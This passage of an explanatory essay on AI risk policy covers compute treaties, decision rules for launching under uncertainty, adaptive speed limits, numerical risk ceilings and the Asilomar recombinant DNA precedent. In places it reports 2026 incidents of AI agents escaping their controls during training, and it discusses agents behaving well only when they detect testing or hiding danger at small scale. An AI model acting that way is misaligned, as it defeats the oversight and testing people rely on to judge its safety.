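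The weak point is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. At a sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. The limit on chips would also weaken. Sixteen chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second need about two years to reach 10²⁴. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months.

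The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but eventually it would have to monitor ordinary computers, which the authors consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. Inspectors might get no warning of another jump like that.

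So the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and making sure that approved training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and compare the ban to the limits on nuclear and chemical weapons work. But an algorithm is easier to hide than a centrifuge, because a few people can develop one on paper and test it on a small number of chips. Inspectors would also have to recognise a banned idea when they found it. The ban would probably slow algorithmic progress a good deal, since most researchers obey the law and share their results, but is unlikely to stop it.

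Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist. They proposed building up to it in stages, starting with measures that increase transparency and confidence. Gradual steps are more realistic, but with each year spent on them, there are more chips to find and a given amount of computing power becomes more dangerous. If the treaty came into force and then began to fail, its members might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

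## How much remaining risk is acceptable

However long they wait, developers who want advanced AI will eventually have to switch it on without being sure it is safe. People therefore need a way to decide how much risk to accept, even when they disagree about how large it is.

### Four rules for one choice

Suppose a developer has finished an advanced AI, and society can launch it now or wait a year. Nobody knows whether the design is sound or flawed. Using invented figures, launching a sound AI is worth 100 points now but 98 next year, because some people will die or suffer in the meantime. Launching a flawed AI kills everyone and is worth 0. Carrying on without advanced AI is worth 40.

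Under the expected-value rule, people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. If *p* is the chance of a flaw, launching now is worth 100(1 − *p*). If people learn nothing during the year and launch anyway, waiting is worth 98(1 − *p*), which is always less. But suppose that a year of tests would reveal any flaw, and that people would then abandon the AI. Waiting is then worth

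98(1 − *p*) + 40*p*,

which beats launching now whenever *p* is above about 4.8%. This is a clear answer for anyone who knows whether *p* is 1% or 10%.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The worst result of launching is extinction and the worst result of waiting is a world without advanced AI, so maximin favours waiting. It would favour waiting even if the chance of a flaw were one in a trillion, which is hard to defend.

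The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy and has many versions. Under a common one, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against a serious threat. This version also favours waiting, but only if the threat is credible. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle, notes that everyone working on it seems to agree that far-fetched fantasies do not warrant precaution.

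A fourth approach starts from the fact that people can launch later if they wait now, but cannot undo a fatal launch. Keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for the option of preventing it later. In the example, the option costs 2 points, and it lets people back out with 40 points if the AI is flawed. If tests detect a flaw with probability *d*, and never raise a false alarm, the option is worth buying when

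40*dp* > 2(1 − *p*).

If the chance of a flaw is 10%, a year's wait is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least 45% of flaws. At a 50% chance, catching 5% is enough, and at 1%, even perfect tests don't justify the wait. If nobody would act on the results, *d* is effectively zero and waiting has no benefit.

### When waiting could be catastrophic too

Suppose that a careless rival might launch its own AI during the year, or that an engineered pandemic might strike. The worst outcome of waiting is then also extinction, so maximin ranks launching and waiting equally. The precautionary principle, applied evenly, forbids both, which was the problem with Leitl's rule in 2001. Even the option-value argument weakens, because waiting can close off choices too.

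The expected-value rule still works when waiting carries its own risk of extinction, but it then requires two disputed probabilities instead of one. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw and the tests are perfect, for example, waiting a year is better as long as the chance of extinction from waiting is below about 2.4%.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to narrow it so that it does not rule out everything. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) considers cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He thinks that eliminating the worst case, though tempting, has serious problems if it would impose high risks and costs, give up very large benefits or create new uncertain risks. A decades-long worldwide ban on AI might do all three, while a few months of testing by a developer with a comfortable lead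 would do much less harm of any kind.

Sunstein also describes how the philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed the principle, using conditions that John Rawls set for maximin. Gardiner imagined a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. Gardiner concluded that people should avoid the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain from the risk, and face a realistic threat of an outcome they could hardly accept.

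The case for caution fits advanced AI only partly. The threat is realistic and estimates of its probability are unreliable, but many people care a great deal about what they might gain. A healthy young person may lose little by waiting ten years for new medicines, but someone with terminal cancer may die before they arrive. The cautious option must also lead to a tolerable outcome, and a pause may not do so if rivals carry on.

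Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, asks for consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. If barely imaginable disasters are enough to rule out a launch, they are also enough to rule out a pause. People can often break the tie by requiring better evidence on both sides. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that AI agents can escape their controls, and there is also good evidence that a leader that stops for long enough will lose its lead. There is much less evidence that a three-month pause would be catastrophic, so a consistent standard could allow a short pause while rejecting an indefinite one by a single country.

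Sunstein suggests break-even analysis for cases where people can at least agree on a range. In the original example, the break-even point is 4.8%. If everyone puts the chance of a flaw between 5% and 50%, they should wait, and they don't need to settle the exact figure. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, the decision depends on which estimate is right. He rejects the old suggestion of treating all possibilities as equally likely when nobody knows the odds. Under that rule, if the design is either sound or flawed, the chance of a flaw is one half, but distinguishing two kinds of flaw raises it to two thirds without anyone having learned anything.

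Better evidence would not end every disagreement. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people are pessimistic because they cannot assign precise probabilities, and others would give more weight to bad outcomes even if they could. Two people might therefore agree that the chance of a flaw is exactly 3% and still disagree about waiting, because only one of them would give up 2 points to avoid a 3% chance of extinction.

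### Learning before committing

People can also expand their use of AI gradually and learn from the results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy in which many sectors can adopt a new technology while society learns how dangerous it is. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and then faster. But if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because productivity growth also increases the damage a mistake could do.

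Firms do not adopt a technology at the best pace on their own when other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman found that applying the same regulation to every sector helps but does not generally solve the problem. A power grid might need to wait longer than an advertising agency, for example. Setting different rules for each sector is useful for AI that does damage where people use it, but less useful for a superintelligence that could escape from the laboratory before any sector had adopted it.

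*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by doing, as they develop or deploy more of it, or by waiting, as side effects appear and research continues. Learning by doing risks irreversibly expanding a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, society gains from expanding a technology if it is good and loses if it is bad. The firm that controls the technology has similar interests but takes more risk than society would like, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this cap an adaptive speed limit because it depends on what the regulator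 learns. For example, a regulator might let companies double the number of AI agents they run each quarter, but bar any increase after a serious incident.

They proved that no other rule gives society a better guaranteed result, whatever the firm privately knows and whichever such bias it has. The intuition is that the firm is more eager to expand than society is, so if it goes slower than the cap, it probably has a reason that society would share. The regulator can therefore leave the firm free below the cap. When the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only rule that both offers that guarantee and gives the regulator no reason to replace it later.

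This protects society when the regulator knows little about the firm, but it does not resolve disagreement about the danger. The regulator calculates the cap from an initial probability that the technology is bad. At 30%, the cap might hardly let the technology grow, while at 1% it might barely restrain it. The model also has a single firm and no foreign rival. It assumes that the firm loses if the technology is bad, which is not true of a company that expects to make its money before the harm appears. And small steps are informative only if the danger shows at small scale, where a deceptive AI would try to hide it.

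Some economists would rather hold companies liable for harm than restrict them in advance. Gans, who also studied regulation under uncertainty, found that liability often works better. It has clear advantages for harms that people can survive, because courts can see what actually happened, but it can't address extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

### The objection from unreliable probabilities

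The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think nobody has probabilities good enough for decisions like these. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change the world slowly, as electricity did. They hold that a reliable probability has to come from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. For an AI catastrophe, people have neither, only personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

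Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They exclude nuclear war from this category because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable the future is.

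They also think some precautions would increase the danger. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful AI, many products would depend on the same models and share their weaknesses, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study safety properly. Enforcement would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. Governments could strengthen computer security, build early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and screen orders for dangerous biological materials. These measures would help whether or not AI turned out to be catastrophic. They concede that spreading powerful models widely, which they also favour, might make a superintelligence harder to control.

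*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, accepts that precaution is sometimes justified. It requires stronger justification when nobody has demonstrated the harm, when a rule burdens people who would not cause it, or when a government bypasses normal law-making. The paper cites the US government's past restrictions on encryption software, which were imposed because criminals might use it. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. The paper also argues that restricting the leading models gains only a few months before others match them.

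The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are not well grounded either. Two groups of skilled forecasters had disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. It also recalls that in early March 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. It mainly argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as though it were certainly absent.

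The asteroid example supports this reply better than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If research can show whether a risk is zero, people have a strong reason to do it before taking an irreversible step. Astronomers could wait for better measurements because nothing they did would bring YR4 closer, whereas AI developers are building the thing whose danger is in dispute.

Unreliable probabilities are no better a reason to oppose a precaution than to adopt one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that would be lost to restrictions. Their preference for leaving companies free therefore depends mostly on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That principle deserves weight, but reasonable people can also object to facing a risk of extinction so that a company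 can build what it likes.

The events of 2026 support each side in part. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The OpenAI agents did their damage during training and evaluation, before anyone had trusted them with such decisions. But better security, which is a form of resilience, would probably have stopped them. OpenAI then spent much of its August pause on security, so a pause can be one way of building resilience. Resilience would be a poor substitute for alignment if AI became much better at attacking systems than people were at defending them, or if the AIs defending those systems were misaligned too.

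Some preparation makes sense even before the dispute is settled. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, recommends acting early, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### What a numerical limit can rest on

A regulator can set a risk ceiling instead of deciding each case separately. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must create less than a 1% existential risk a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates.

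A risk of 1% a month adds up to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11% a year, for one company. For three companies, it is about 30% a year and 42% over 18 months. The AI Futures Project derived the 1% limit from an example, which Gan also used, and stressed that it was highly uncertain about the numbers. It did not argue that this level of risk is acceptable in itself. In the example, assessors put the risk from an unrestrained race at 75% and think limits could cut it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is roughly 1% per company per month. The limit therefore reflects how far one country might reduce the risk alone, and would change with the assessors' estimates.

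Suppose people instead started from the total risk they were willing to accept. If that total is *B*, spread evenly over *N* company-months, the monthly ceiling for each company is

1 − (1 − *B*)^(1/*N*).

To keep the total risk to 1% across three companies over 18 months, each company's risk must stay below about 0.019% a month, or one in 5,400. Given how much safety research Gan's far looser ceiling required, this one might amount to a very long halt.

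Other industries accept much less risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows each failure condition that would be catastrophic for an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. Engineers derived that limit from past accident rates. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Engineers therefore set a target of one in ten million for all such faults together. They assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about a hundred ways and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

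In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the allowance was about 5 in 10 million a year. A single company at the AI Futures Project's example limit would expose everyone on Earth to more than 200,000 times that risk. The commission can be this strict partly because people have other ways of generating electricity. If the only alternative to a 40% risk really were a 75% risk, the 40% risk would be the better choice, but it would still be appalling.

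Nuclear regulators also use a working target of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation, which they can compare with the accident record. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the target rate. Engineers can also estimate how likely rare accidents are from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which break often enough to measure.

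AI has no such record for existential catastrophe. Assessors relying on a clean record alone would need about 300 company-months without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a company's monthly risk is below 1%. Three companies would take more than eight years to build up that record, or about 450 years if the ceiling were 0.019%. Each clean month would also be evidence only about that month's models, which developers replace long before the record is complete. Measuring how often individual safeguards fail is more practical, but multiplying those rates together is valid only if no single clever plan can defeat several safeguards at once.

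Even the method of averaging risk estimates can decide whether a company passes. If three assessors put its monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the mean is 3.7% and the median is 1%. Under a 2% ceiling, the company would fail if the mean were used but pass if the median were used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers. The measurement methods, the thresholds and the institutions that would do the assessing were among the framework's least specified parts.

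The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its system depends on competent assessors, that companies would press them for low estimates, and that a hostile government could misuse their judgments. A risk ceiling may still be useful if nobody mistakes it for a measurement. Assessors who cannot distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 1% risk might still distinguish a plan that is probably very dangerous from one that is much safer. Regulators could also limit things they can count, such as how often a model breaks out of a test environment or how many minutes staff need to shut it down. Someone would then have to show how those counts relate to the danger people care about.

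### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the kinds of experiment that worried them most, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and using bacteria to copy DNA from animal viruses.

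In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. Nobody could say how dangerous the work was, but they agreed that most of it could resume under containment that matched the estimated danger. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory with sensible habits. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms or cabinets, and bacteria so weakened that they would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The conference advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

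Later experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In one, NIH scientists exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its rules a few years after issuing them.

Scientists stopped for about seven months and did not demand proof of safety before they started again. They used the time to agree on precautions, with stricter ones where they expected more danger, and later revised them as they learned more. This is close to what many supporters of a temporary AI pause want.

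The comparison fails on containment. Biologists could cripple a bacterium and still use it to copy DNA, but the abilities that make an AI agent useful, such as planning, writing software and finding ways around obstacles, also help it to escape. An AI agent may also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, which a bacterium cannot do. Biologists could test the outcomes they feared most on a few mice, but nobody can test a superintelligence at a scale where its failure would certainly be harmless.

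Stopping was easier too. Much of the research took place in universities that depended on public grants, so the NIH could withdraw money from anyone who broke its rules. The biotechnology industry barely existed, and a delay of some months did most researchers little harm. Even so, the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

Asilomar is also weaker evidence of good judgment than people often assume. The scientists estimated the dangers largely by guesswork, and the lack of any disaster afterward may only mean that the experiments had been fairly safe all along. The episode is good evidence that researchers can agree to stop work and later resume it, but it gives little reason to think that containment based on rough estimates would hold against something really dangerous.

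### Who may accept the risk for others

The people at Asilomar were mainly deciding about their own field, and some of those living near their laboratories objected. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments. It appointed a board of residents without expertise in the field, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the work with additional safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977.

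The residents did not need to be biologists to do this. Experts can estimate a risk, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide how much of it other people should bear. AI assessors could likewise estimate whether a company's monthly risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%, and a publicly accountable body could set the maximum allowed.

People may take large risks with their own lives, as climbers and surgical patients do. Governments expose people to small risks without asking each of them, for example by allowing cars on the roads, but the danger from traffic is limited and almost everyone gets some benefit from it. An existential risk from AI has no such limit, and nobody could move away from it or be compensated afterwards. Since neither a launch nor a delay could win everyone's consent, the most anyone can ask for is a fair procedure, in which the people at risk can influence the decision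 and know what the decision-makers believe about the danger.

Polls show that the present pace of AI development has little support among Americans, far more of whom think it is too fast than too slow. Many people in the industry are uneasy as well. The AI Futures Project reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to control the pace.

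The polls are not evidence of how dangerous AI is, since most respondents have no special knowledge of it. They also don't show what people would give up for a slower pace. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or schools might change their mind on hearing that a delay could also postpone a cure for a disease. A better poll would describe a particular delay, its likely drawbacks, and a range of expert estimates of the danger, and ask whether people wanted the delay. But the existing polls make it hard for a company to claim that the public has accepted the risk by buying its products.

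People in much of Asia tend to be more enthusiastic about AI than people in Europe and North America. A country with poor hospitals may have more to gain from rapid progress, though it may have less say over who receives the benefits. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a ceiling of 1% a month set in Washington would mostly apply to people who cannot vote in American elections.
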